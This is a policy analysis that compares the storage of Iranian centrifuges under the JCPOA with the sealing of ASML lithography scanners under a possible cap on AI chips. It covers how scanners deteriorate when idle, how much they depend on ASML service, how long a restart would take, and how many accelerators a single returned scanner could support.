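The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* took a more favorable view of storage. It argued that Iran could dismantle and store the machines fairly easily, and that the IAEA would immediately detect any attempt to remove and reinstall them. The knowledge Iran had gained from running them was irreversible but might only slightly affect the 12-month breakout time.

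Prompt detection would let other governments use all of the remaining time but would not lengthen it, so it does not address the worry of Albright's institute. It also depended on surveillance recordings and daily access on request. The IAEA had lost both in February 2021, and a revived deal would have had to restore and maintain them.

Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly other governments can respond. Misztal and Ruhe thought that less than two months could make it hard to detect and stop an attempt, and their estimates for a revived deal were well above that until 2026. Levite considered a year enough for diplomacy and three months probably too little. Five or six months falls between these, so a government with reliable inspections and a prepared response could reasonably accept it. But Misztal and Ruhe estimated that breakout time would shrink to three months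 or less by 2030 as the deal's limits expired.

In 2015, Brookings raised another objection to destroying centrifuges. If Iran destroyed its spare IR-1s, it would ask to keep a production line to replace machines that broke. Legitimate purchases and manufacturing would make it harder for intelligence agencies to spot parts going to a secret plant. This is a good argument for keeping some IR-1s, since Iran used several hundred as replacements. It hardly applies to the advanced machines, because the deal gave Iran no production cascades of them to maintain.

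Destruction would also have achieved less than its supporters hoped if Iran could quickly build replacements. Replacing 1,850 advanced centrifuges would have taken several years at the several hundred a year Iran was making after the sabotage, but a year or less at the several thousand a year it had planned for. Albright's institute therefore also called for a moratorium on building and operating centrifuge workshops. Without one, Iran could have destroyed every stored machine and still reached its 2025 numbers with a modest delay.

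Levite proposed a compromise that also covered production. Iran would send its advanced centrifuges, their components and the equipment for making them to a third country until 2031, and would disable or convert the halls where the centrifuges had been running. Iran would still own all of this, but it could no longer recover the machines by breaking a seal. The third country would have to be willing to refuse an early return, and Iran might well have seen the arrangement as equivalent to destroying the equipment.

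On balance, the record supports storage for the IR-1s and a stronger measure, such as destruction or export, for the advanced machines. The IR-1s were useful as spares and would have added little to a breakout. The IR-2ms had almost no permitted use, saved Iran the most time and were probably the first advanced machines it reinstalled in large numbers. Destroying or exporting them in 2016 would have delayed Iran longer than sealing them did, but only until Iran could make replacements. A chipmaker can't build its own scanners, so it would have a stronger reason than Iran had to insist on storage rather than destruction or export.

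## What idling and storage do to a lithography scanner

A chipmaker would agree to store its surplus scanners only if it expected them to work afterwards. Iran's centrifuges still enriched uranium after years in Hall B without power or gas, but a scanner is harder to preserve. Several of its parts need clean gas, pure water, a vacuum or a steady temperature even when it is idle, and an owner who finds damage usually has to call the manufacturer.

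### The parts that need protecting

The light in an advanced DUV scanner comes from an excimer laser, which sends high-voltage pulses through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. Fluorine slowly reacts with the metal inside the laser, so the gas deteriorates even when the laser is off, though much faster in use. An owner who stopped the laser for months would probably replace the mixture with an inert gas. If moist air leaked in, it could react with fluorine compounds on the walls to form hydrofluoric acid, which would corrode the chamber. The electrodes, however, erode with every pulse, so they last longer if the laser is idle.

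The projection lens is a tall column of precisely aligned optical elements. Clean, dry gas flows around them, because oxygen absorbs some of the 193 nm light and traces of organic vapour can leave a film on the glass. The lens meets its specification only within a very narrow temperature range. Some lenses contain calcium fluoride, a crystal that can crack if it warms or cools too quickly.

In an immersion scanner, ultrapure water flows between the lens and the wafer. Bacteria could grow in water left standing in the pipes, and water that dried on a surface could leave a residue. Either could later cause defects on wafers, so an owner would have to keep the water moving or drain and dry the whole system.

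The wafer rides on a stage, and most modern scanners have two so they can measure one wafer while printing another. The stages hardly wear while idle, but the water that cools their motors can corrode the pipes if nobody maintains it, and technicians would have to recalibrate the position sensors after a long stop.

An EUV scanner has no lens or immersion water, but it works in a vacuum and has a far more complicated light source. A powerful carbon-dioxide laser vaporises droplets of tin to produce the light. Like the excimer laser, the carbon-dioxide laser contains gases that need renewing, though none as corrosive as fluorine. The tin melts at 232 °C, and heaters keep it liquid on its way to a nozzle much narrower than a human hair. If the heaters stop, the tin solidifies, and technicians might have to replace the droplet generator rather than reheat it.

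Some of the vaporised tin lands on the collector, the curved mirror that gathers the EUV light. Hydrogen flowing through the source slows the build-up by turning tin into a gas that the pumps remove, but owners still have to replace the collector from time to time. An idle source adds no tin, but if air gets in, the tin already on the mirror oxidises and probably becomes harder to clean off.

The other mirrors guide the light to the wafer. Each carries dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so small losses multiply. If contamination made each of ten mirrors 1 per cent less reflective, the light reaching the wafer would fall by almost 10 per cent:

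1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

The scanner would then take longer to expose each wafer. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that small deviations in alignment, temperature or vibration also reduce the share of good chips. A stored scanner could therefore switch on normally and still be unfit for production.

### Four ways to leave a scanner idle

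An owner can leave a scanner idle with everything running, switch most of it off, empty it where it stands or take it apart. The requirements in the table are inferences from how the parts work, and the actual ones would depend on ASML's instructions for each model.

| State | What the scanner still needs | What can deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Standby with all systems live | Much of its normal power, all its gases, cooling water, a working cleanroom and routine servicing | Laser gas, pumps and other parts that age while running |
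| Powered down in place, but clean and at a steady temperature | Some power for temperature control and sensors, clean gas or a vacuum, a cleanroom and regular checks | Calibration, standing water, solidified tin |
| Drained, purged and left in place | Dry inert gas behind closed ports, a clean and dry room, occasional checks for leaks | Rubber seals, hoses, electronics, optical surfaces if air gets in |
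| Dismantled, crated and warehoused | Airtight wrapping, dry gas or a drying agent, a steady temperature and protection from shocks | Alignment between modules, optics exposed to shock or condensation |

Standby preserves the machine best but uses a lot of electricity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, worked with suppliers on a power-saving mode for EUV scanners. In 2024 the mode cut a scanner's power draw by 44 per cent while it was on, so the scanner still drew more than half its usual power. The saving over the year was about 8 per cent, which suggests the scanners spent less than a fifth of their time in the mode, presumably in short breaks between jobs.

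Keeping a scanner in this mode all year would still cost little compared with its price. Suppose an EUV scanner normally draws one megawatt, a common round figure. At 56 per cent of that, it would use 4.9 million kilowatt-hours a year. TrendForce (2025) valued TSMC's electricity savings at about 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the scanner's electricity would cost roughly $580,000. TSMC's fab tools use only 46 per cent of its electricity, and the systems that support them use the rest. Adding a proportionate share for those systems brings the total to about $1.3 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the cheapest EUV scanner. Gases, parts and engineers would add to this.

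The second state would cut the electricity bill further while keeping the lens or mirrors clean and in position. The owner of a DUV scanner could turn off the laser and park the stages but leave the gas flowing around the lens. An EUV scanner would need more preparation. The owner would have to let the tin solidify or remove it, then either keep the pumps running or fill the vessel with dry nitrogen. Someone would also have to watch for faults, because a failed pump or temperature controller can do more harm to an unattended machine than to one engineers use every day.

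A drained and purged scanner needs almost nothing from its own systems, but it still needs a cleanroom around it. In a working fab this adds little cost, since the chipmaker has to run the cleanroom anyway, though the scanner would take up floor space that the fab could use for something else. If a cap closed a whole fab, the owner would have to run the air filters and temperature control solely to preserve idle machines, and would have a strong incentive to move the scanners to a warehouse.

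ASML routinely crates new scanners because it delivers them in pieces. An EUV scanner fills about 40 freight containers. These shipments show that the modules can survive weeks of travel in good packaging, but not that they would survive ten years in a warehouse. Crating would save the owner the cost of the cleanroom and most maintenance, but the machine would lose the alignment between its modules, and a single hard knock or leaking wrapper could ruin a very expensive part.

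Removal apparently did Iran's centrifuges little harm. For scanners, removal is the most thorough form of storage but also the riskiest for the owner. Chipmakers would therefore probably press for one of the options that leave the scanners in place, even though other governments would want them off the production floor.

### Scanners that have stood idle

Chipmakers rarely leave such expensive machines unused, so the known cases are mostly short, partial or poorly documented.

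In 2022, rumours spread that TSMC would switch off four EUV scanners at Fab 15B, one of its plants in Taiwan. Analysts at a US brokerage thought this might be true, according to the Taiwanese financial reporter 林. Demand for phones and computers was weakening, and the analysts estimated that TSMC was using less than 95 per cent of its 7 nm and 6 nm capacity, and that this could fall below 90 per cent the next year. They thought planned upgrades were also part of the reason. TSMC declined to comment and said it carried out routine maintenance and upgrades under an annual plan.

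Even if the rumour was correct, the four scanners would be a poor test of storage, because engineers would have been upgrading them. Fab 15B was certainly using EUV scanners in September 2025, when it became one of the first three TSMC plants to introduce the power-saving mode. TSMC expected to extend the mode to all its EUV scanners by the end of that year and was considering a similar one for DUV machines.

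South Korea offers a closer parallel to a warehouse under seal. Mobile World Live reported that three traders in used chipmaking equipment told the Financial Times in 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two large memory-chip makers, had been storing used machines in warehouses since 2022 instead of selling them. The companies feared the machines would end up in China and cause trouble with the US government. Another source said some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia.

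The traders described chipmaking equipment in general, so it is unclear how many of the machines were scanners or how well the machines survived storage. The companies no longer needed these machines, whereas an owner under a cap would want its scanners back in working order. Still, the case shows that chipmakers will store equipment for two years for purely political reasons, without a treaty requiring it.

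The trade in used scanners is better evidence that DUV machines can survive being taken apart. ASML buys back old systems, reconditions them or their parts at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, and sells them to new owners, according to its *Revitalization through refurbishment*. ASML's *Our products* lists the PAS 5500, a scanner family from the 1990s.

ASML specialists, with access to original parts and specifications, repaired and reassembled these machines before they printed again. The trade is therefore much stronger evidence that storage can work with ASML's help than without it. Most of the machines were also older and less precise than the immersion and EUV scanners that matter for AI chips.

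At least one scanner seems to have gone unused because its owner failed. Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese start-up also known as HSMC, received an ASML scanner in December 2019 and pledged it to a bank a month later as collateral for a loan. The filing listed the machine as new and not yet in use. The company closed in 2021 without producing any chips.

China has also bought a great many immersion scanners ahead of tighter export controls, but that does not mean they are in crates. An estimate in 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts the total at 343 ASML machines by early 2026:

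| Model | Machines imported |
|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and older | about 45 |
| NXT:1980i | about 270 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2100i | 6 |

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gives a count of cumulative imports, which does not show how many of the machines it calls a stockpile are running, waiting for installation or out of order. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 are in operation. If that is right, few can still be in their crates.

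### Engineers, parts and software

Scanners need frequent attention even without a serious fault. They drift out of calibration, and their light sources, optics and stages contain parts that engineers must replace on a schedule. Chinese chipmakers can do some of the daily maintenance, but they still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules and solve difficult faults, according to 虎嗅网.

ASML has about 10,000 customer-support employees, roughly two for each of its more than 5,000 machines in use at the end of 2022. Some work full-time at chip plants. EUV scanners need even more support. Evertiq's *ASML* reports that each one takes many technicians to run, and that ASML can disable these machines remotely.

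ASML fulfils more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours (ASML's *Customer support*). A chipmaker that can count on next-day delivery has little reason to keep a full set of spares, so it would struggle if deliveries stopped. It also could not easily find another source for the most specialised parts. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors, and Cymer, based in California, makes light sources. A government could therefore restrict parts at several points in the supply chain, but it would need several other governments to agree.

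Engineers also need software to calibrate the scanner and find faults, and ASML updates that software as customers change their processes. According to @lithos_graphein, the scanner produces data about its own condition that even the fabs running it can't see. An owner with a scanner in its possession and skilled engineers of its own could therefore still be unable to diagnose some faults.

Gilli and colleagues similarly argue that having an EUV machine would not give China the maintenance skills needed to run it competitively. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence had become public by late July.

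A scanner kept in standby would depend on ASML even before anyone tried to restart it, because it would still need visits from engineers. A crated scanner would need few visits or none, but its owner would need a large team to reassemble it. An agreement that kept scanners in standby would have to give ASML regular access, and inspectors would need a way to tell preservation work from preparations for a restart.

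### The dispute over banning service in China

The United States has debated since 2024 whether to use this dependence against Chinese chipmakers. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before Dutch export controls took effect that January. The Dutch later required export licences for more DUV models but have not imposed a general ban on servicing.

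The MATCH Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of all immersion DUV scanners to China and further restrict service there (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The bill's definition of service covers repairs and calibration, on site or remote, as well as software updates, fault diagnosis, training and help with adjusting the production process. Allies would have 150 days to match the US rules, after which Washington could impose its own restrictions on any foreign-made machine that used American technology.

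The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. By late November, Congress was discussing whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, with votes expected around mid-December. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States was not the boss of Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. If the bill passes, the Netherlands plans to ask Washington not to enforce it.

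Supporters of a ban expect it to work quickly. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML itself, and that with continued service the Chinese fleet could run indefinitely. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) also gives an interval of six months, which it attributes to a single expert. It predicts that a ban would significantly degrade the fleet in just a year, whereas continued service might extend the life of a machine to 30 years. Some experts go further and expect all the machines affected to be inoperable within a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

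Other evidence points to a slower decline. Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and much longer without a spare part, according to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*. A machine that misses a service visit may keep running but print less accurately or break down more often, and a chipmaker that cares more about output than cost might accept that for some time.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that the machines would stop if ASML left. He said in November that another company would immediately start servicing them under a different brand. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports his claim that this has already happened with other manufacturers' equipment, and that those fabs are still running. ASML would simply lose its knowledge of the machines' condition and its control over them.

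Fouquet has a financial interest in this argument. Managing installed machines brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28 per cent of its revenue. Bank of America has estimated that a full ban on immersion sales and service in China would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. He also did not name the other manufacturers, and their equipment may have been simpler to maintain than an immersion scanner. But the supporters' forecast of failure within a year is hardly better supported, because it relies on unnamed experts.

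@lithos_graphein thinks a ban would do lasting damage to the controls. A Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could take over maintaining about 350 machines worth more than $25 billion, study them part by part and collect data that ASML now keeps to itself. That would teach it how ASML improves its scanners and eventually allow China to build its own. The long-term risk is plausible, though @lithos_graphein also argues that China is a long way from making competitive immersion scanners. Gilli and colleagues would add that studying a machine does not transfer the experience of building it.

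The most likely result lies between the two sides' predictions. Without ASML, Chinese engineers would probably keep many DUV scanners running with spare parts, independent repairers and parts salvaged from failed machines. Salvage could make a large difference. Suppose 30 per cent of the working scanners broke down each year and nobody could buy parts for them. Without salvage, only 17 per cent would be left after five years. If each scanner taken apart supplied parts to repair two others, the annual loss would fall to 10 per cent, and 59 per cent would be left. These figures are illustrative and assume that the same part does not fail in every machine.

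Surplus scanners in storage would be an excellent source of parts. Iran was allowed to take whole IR-1s out of Hall B to replace broken ones. A chipmaker would more often want a laser module or a stage motor than a whole scanner, so an inspector who only counted sealed machines could miss that some had been stripped of parts for use on the production line.

### Compared with a stored centrifuge

A centrifuge is also a precision machine, but once clean and dry, it needs very little in storage. An IR-1 is roughly as tall as a person, so one hall can hold thousands, and they don't need to be connected to anything.

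Iran could also tolerate some losses. If one in ten of its 13,034 surplus centrifuges had failed in storage, it would still have had more than 11,700 left. @lithos_graphein's valuation of the Chinese fleet implies that an immersion scanner is worth about $70 million, so a chipmaker that stored 30 and lost three would lose more than $200 million. It would therefore want much stronger guarantees about temperature, handling and maintenance than Iran needed, and probably compensation if inspectors or a power cut damaged a machine.

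The biggest difference is that Iran could repair the damage itself, while a chipmaker would have to ask ASML for parts and engineers. If the chipmaker had broken the seals in defiance of the Dutch government, ASML might be unable to help, and the EUV scanners could stay idle for a long time. Sealing DUV scanners would offer less security, because independent engineers already know more about them and could take parts from hundreds of similar machines.

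## How soon a sealed scanner could make chips again

An owner that breaks the seal on a stored scanner has to get the machine printing to specification, run wafers through the rest of the fab and package the chips. The fab work and packaging take about five months. Getting the scanner ready would probably add two to ten weeks if it had stayed clean and in place, and could add five to eleven months if it were a crated EUV scanner. Iran, by comparison, took about two months from giving notice to collecting enriched uranium from reinstalled centrifuges.

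These estimates mix published figures with inference. Companies announce how long their newest machines take to install and how quickly their fabs recover from accidents, but apparently no one has published a restart time for an advanced scanner that stood idle for years.

### From the broken seal to the first chips

Opening a seal takes minutes, and the owner might spend a day checking the machine before switching it on. The owner also has to move a crated scanner back to the fab. ASML's High-NA EUV scanner travels in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, according to AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel*. A warehouse near the fab would shorten the trip to a few days, but the owner would still need free space in the cleanroom.

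Reassembly is the longest step for a crated machine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* forecast that 250 engineers from ASML and Intel would need about six months to assemble Intel's first High-NA scanner, then weeks or months to calibrate it. ASML shipped the first machine of this type in late 2023, and it exposed its first wafer in the third quarter of 2024 (Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*). Engineers should reassemble a familiar model faster.

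The only estimate for standard EUV scanners is a rough one. Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that shipping a new machine in pieces, reassembling it and retesting it takes "many, many months". ASML does not seem to publish a comparable figure for DUV scanners, new or resold. They are simpler machines, so one to three months is a reasonable guess.

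Engineers next restore the conditions the scanner needs to make light. For a DUV machine, they refill the laser with fresh gas, bring the lens to a steady temperature and restart the water system. An EUV machine takes longer because they have to pump out the air, melt the tin and tune the lasers to hit the droplets.

Calibration then brings the machine back to the required accuracy. According to Patel, the layers of an advanced chip have to line up to within about 3 nm. They also have to line up when different scanners print them. Van Gerven reports in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that ASML specifies a matching error of 0.9 nm between its NXE:3800E machines. A scanner that returned after several years would have to match others that engineers had kept adjusting in the meantime.

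Finally, the owner qualifies the machine by printing test wafers, counting stray particles and measuring the results. The table shows how many weeks each step takes.

| Step | DUV, in place | EUV, in place | DUV, crated | EUV, crated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | none | none | up to 1 | 1–2 |
| Reassembly | none | none | 4–12 | 13–26 |
| Clean gas or vacuum, light source | up to 1 | 1–3 | 1 | 1–3 |
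| Calibration | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–13 |
| Qualification | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| **Scanner ready** | 2–5 | 3–10 | 8–21 | 21–48 |
| Wafers in the fab | 11–17 | 10–15 | 11–17 | 10–15 |
| Testing and packaging | 8–14 | 8–14 | 8–14 | 8–14 |
| **First finished chips** | 21–36 | 21–39 | 27–52 | 39–77 |

The upper figures for reassembling and calibrating a crated EUV scanner come from the High-NA installation. The other figures above "Scanner ready" are estimates for a case in which ASML provides engineers, parts and software.

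An industry rule of thumb is that a wafer spends one to one and a half days in the fab for each lithography layer. Patel counts about 70 layers for a 3 nm chip, 20 of them printed with EUV, so by this rule the chip takes 10 to 15 weeks. A 7 nm chip made only with DUV takes slightly longer because it has more than 80 lithography steps.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, gives a central estimate of ten weeks for turning a finished wafer into packaged AI accelerators, the kind of processor that a cap would cover. Each accelerator combines one or more pieces of logic silicon, called dies, with stacks of fast memory. Workers test and cut up the wafer in one to four weeks, then take about eight more to join the dies to the memory, assemble the package and test it. Adding 12 or 13 weeks in the fab brings the total to a little over 22 weeks, which fits ASML's figure of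 up to six months from blank wafer to finished chip.

An owner could therefore have its first accelerators about five to nine months after breaking the seal on a scanner left in place, whether DUV or EUV. If the scanner had been crated, it would take six months to a year for DUV and nine to eighteen months for EUV.

### Which steps can overlap

Few of the steps in restarting a single scanner can overlap. An EUV machine makes no usable light without a vacuum, engineers can't calibrate the optics without light, and they learn little from test wafers until calibration is finished. But they can check the wafer stages while the pumps are running, and service the machines that coat and develop the wafers while work on the scanner continues.

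An owner can also restart several scanners at once if it has enough specialists. Restarting twenty crated machines together, at 250 people each, would take 5,000 people. That equals half of ASML's customer-support staff, although some of the 250 in Oregon worked for Intel. Scanners left in place would need far fewer people each, so an owner could restart many of them together, more like centrifuges.

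The owner would save the most time by starting wafers before the scanner was ready. A fab can take a wafer through every step that doesn't need the sealed machine and then hold it. If half the layers were already complete, the first chips would appear five to seven weeks sooner. Memory makers could make the memory chips while the logic wafers were in the fab, and the owner could order the masks, which carry the circuit patterns, months in advance. Most of these preparations would look like ordinary production.

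### Fabs that stopped and restarted

Accidents provide the best evidence of how long a whole fab takes to restart. In February 2021, a winter storm left much of Texas without power and forced chipmakers in Austin, including NXP, to shut down. NXP's two fabs there lost electricity and most of their gas and water on 15 February. The utilities returned late in the month, and on 27 February NXP brought more staff back into the cleanrooms. By mid-March it had resumed initial operations but was still checking that the buildings were safe.

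NXP had to restore heating, cooling and safety systems and test the air before its engineers could touch the production equipment. They then had to check just under 1,000 machines in each fab. Switching the machines on took many days, and getting them ready for production took several more. The cold had also burst copper pipes in the air-handling units, so NXP had to cut the units out and lower replacements through the roof with a crane.

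NXP normally takes about a week to shut down a fab safely for scheduled maintenance and two weeks to restart it. These are probably the closest published figures for a planned closure under a cap, but they don't cover years of storage.

Samsung's fab in Austin took over a month to return to full capacity after the same storm, and the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers, according to Data Center Dynamics. A Samsung executive told investors that the company had known about the outages in advance and recovered sooner than it expected (ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*). The plant makes chips of 14 to 65 nm, according to Verdict, so its recovery is evidence only about DUV equipment.

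TSMC recovered much faster from two earthquakes in Taiwan. After the one in April 2024, it had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within 10 hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce. Newer plants such as Fab 18 reached 80 per cent within 10 hours. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that its EUV scanners were unharmed. But industry sources quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* said lithography machines take longer than other equipment to recalibrate after a quake, because the chipmaker needs help from the supplier.

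A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 again stopped production for only a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). It still cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with about NT$3 billion in 2024 (TSMC). The company had to scrap some of the wafers in process (TSMC, 2025). Equipment that is running again within days can still leave a gap in output, because replacement wafers have to start from the beginning.

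Restarting a stored scanner would take at least three days. TSMC's fabs suffered no power cuts or structural damage in 2024, so their scanners presumably kept their vacuum, temperature and clean gas throughout. The engineers who used them every day were on site, and the settings for each product were up to date. After several years in storage, rubber seals would have aged, ASML would have changed its software and some of those engineers would have left. The fab might also have adopted a production process that the scanner had never run.

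The Texas cases are closer to a long shutdown because the fabs lost their utilities, but even those shutdowns lasted only weeks. In one way, restarting those fabs may have been harder than restarting a stored scanner, because neither company could shut down with its usual care. The owner of a stored scanner could drain, purge and protect it first. Closing a fab under an agreement might avoid the burst pipes, but the owner would still have to test a thousand machines that had stood idle for much longer.

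### The rest of the production line

A returned scanner also needs working deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines, as well as masks, chemicals and experienced staff. If a cap closed the whole fab, the owner would have to restart all of this too. That would take at least NXP's two weeks, but much of the work could go on while engineers prepared an EUV machine.

Most fabs would probably stay open, because a cap on AI chips would still let them make processors for phones and cars. Their other machines would be in daily use, and their staff would stay in practice. The owner would only have to find room on those machines for the extra wafers, for instance by making fewer phone processors. This would be the fastest kind of restart, and inspectors outside the fab would have trouble spotting it because the plant would already be busy.

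A returned EUV scanner would also depend on immersion DUV machines, which still print most layers of every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In Patel's 3 nm example, each wafer needs 20 exposures on EUV scanners and about 50 on other scanners. An owner that had sealed both types would have to return both to service.

Memory and packaging could delay production for longer than any scanner. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 and over 90 per cent of CoWoS, the packaging method for most advanced accelerators, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. The shortage was therefore in memory and packaging. Patel expects the supply of EUV scanners to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029.

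A state can prepare for a memory shortage by stockpiling. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported around seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US restrictions took effect. An accelerator uses about four to eight stacks, so a purchase of that size could supply roughly a million accelerators, though with an older type of memory.

The same dependence makes it hard to use a scanner in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, concludes that covert fabs cannot currently produce frontier AI chips because the plants that make them have to be so large and complex. A scanner's disappearance from a warehouse would be serious mainly if the machine ended up in a fab that was already working.

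### How many scanners make 100,000 accelerators

The output of a returned scanner depends on how fast it exposes wafers, how much of the time it runs and how many exposures each wafer needs:

Wafers per day = (exposures per hour × 24 × share of time running) / exposures per wafer

Patel puts the real speed of an EUV scanner at roughly 75 wafers an hour and its running time at 90 per cent. With 20 EUV exposures per wafer, this gives

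(75 × 24 × 0.9) / 20 = 81 wafers a day.

The number of accelerators on each wafer depends on their size and on how many turn out to be faulty. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A standard approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

N = πr² / S − 2πr / √(2S)

where r is the usable radius and S the area of a die. A wafer 300 mm across with an unusable 3 mm rim has a radius of 147 mm, so N is about 62. Epoch AI's most likely figure for the share of good dies is 60 per cent, in a range of 40 to 70. It estimates that 65 to 95 per cent of packages work, and a failed package also wastes the dies inside it. With 80 per cent, the midpoint, a wafer yields

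62 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 2 ≈ 15 accelerators.

The B200 is made on an older process than 3 nm, so the yield on a 3 nm line could differ. The count also leaves out the other processors and network chips in a data centre, some of which need wafers from the same lines.

On these figures, one EUV scanner supports about 1,200 accelerators a day, or 220,000 in six months of full output. An order of 100,000 would take about 6,700 wafers and less than half of the scanner's time over those six months.

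If the six months instead begin when the first wafer enters the fab, the first accelerators appear after about 22.5 weeks, leaving three and a half weeks of output. At a steady 81 wafers a day per scanner, the owner would need between three and four scanners to make 100,000 accelerators in time.

A hurried owner could manage with fewer scanners by starting all the wafers in the first three and a half weeks. Each wafer returns to the EUV scanner only about once every four days. With 6,700 wafers in process and the EUV layers evenly spaced, the fab would need about 1,500 exposures a day, just under the 1,620 that one scanner can make. That leaves almost no margin for a breakdown, so two scanners would be safer.

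The speed of the scanner is the weakest of these assumptions. ASML's management told investors that the NXE:3800E is rated at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*). That is almost three times Patel's figure. But van Gerven notes that the rating assumes a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Many layers need more light, so each wafer takes longer. SemiAnalysis has accused ASML of consistently overstating throughput by assuming too low a dose.

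Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, argues that the real speed is even lower than Patel's figure. In March, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix disclosed an order for EUV scanners worth nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion). Chen estimates that the order covers about 40 machines and assumes that half of them will serve a new line making 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each. At 58 wafers an hour, that line would need only 15 machines rather than 20, so Chen infers that the actual speed is below about 50. The evidence is thin, since SK hynix may be buying ahead for later expansion, but the figure is useful as a low case.

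The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Accelerators per scanner per day | Scanners for 100,000 in six months of full output | Scanners for 100,000 within six months of the first wafer, at a steady flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 wafers an hour (Patel) | 1,200 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 an hour (Chen) | 800 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 220 an hour (ASML's rating) | 3,500 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Lowest yields, 8 accelerators per wafer | 650 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
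| 25 weeks in the fab and packaging | 1,200 | 0.5 | 11.9 |

None of these changes raises the number of scanners above one for six months of full output. In the last column, the time wafers spend in production matters more than the scanner's speed, because a delay of two and a half weeks uses up most of the remaining time.

Immersion DUV scanners would produce similar numbers of wafers but less powerful chips. If a real machine achieves 60 per cent of Fedasiuk and Torres's theoretical maximum, or about 3,900 exposures a day, and each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the scanner would support about 100 wafers a day. A state would need more 7 nm accelerators than 3 nm ones for the same computing power, and multi-patterning probably lowers the share of good dies.

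Memory and packaging supplies would not prevent production of a single batch of 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator contains 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At Epoch AI's price of about $15 per gigabyte, the batch would need $288 million of HBM, less than 3 per cent of world sales in the last quarter of 2025. If one packaging wafer carries a dozen good accelerators, the batch would need about 8,300 wafers. Epoch AI expects packaging capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

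Ten returned scanners would be harder to supply with memory and packaging. They could make about 1.1 million accelerators every three months, which would need more than a quarter of the HBM sold worldwide in late 2025 and a similar share of the packaging capacity expected for the end of 2026. Beyond some point, extra scanners would help only an owner that had also secured memory and packaging.

AI computing needs EUV capacity for memory as well as logic. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity requires two million EUV exposures, of which 1.1 million are for 3 nm logic and most of the rest are for memory. A state that had to make its own memory might therefore need nearly twice as many scanners as it would for logic alone.

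These results make an inspector's job hard, because losing track of one scanner could matter much more than losing track of one centrifuge. The deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, so a single missing one would hardly have changed its breakout time. Patel thinks 250 to 300 EUV scanners are now in use, and just one could support more than 400,000 accelerators a year if the rest of the production line had enough capacity.

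### Chips have no equivalent of one bomb's worth

Centrifuges returned to use add to a growing stock of enriched uranium, just as returned scanners add to a growing stock of chips. For uranium, governments can compare the stock with the IAEA's threshold of 25 kg of U-235. A state can probably build a bomb with that much, but probably not with much less.

There is no comparable threshold between a harmless stock of accelerators and a dangerous one. More chips let a developer train larger models, run more copies of them or finish sooner. How much that matters depends on what other developers have. Epoch AI estimates shipments of Blackwell accelerators, the family that includes the B200, at 4.5 to 5 million, so a batch of 100,000 would be only about 2 per cent of that total.

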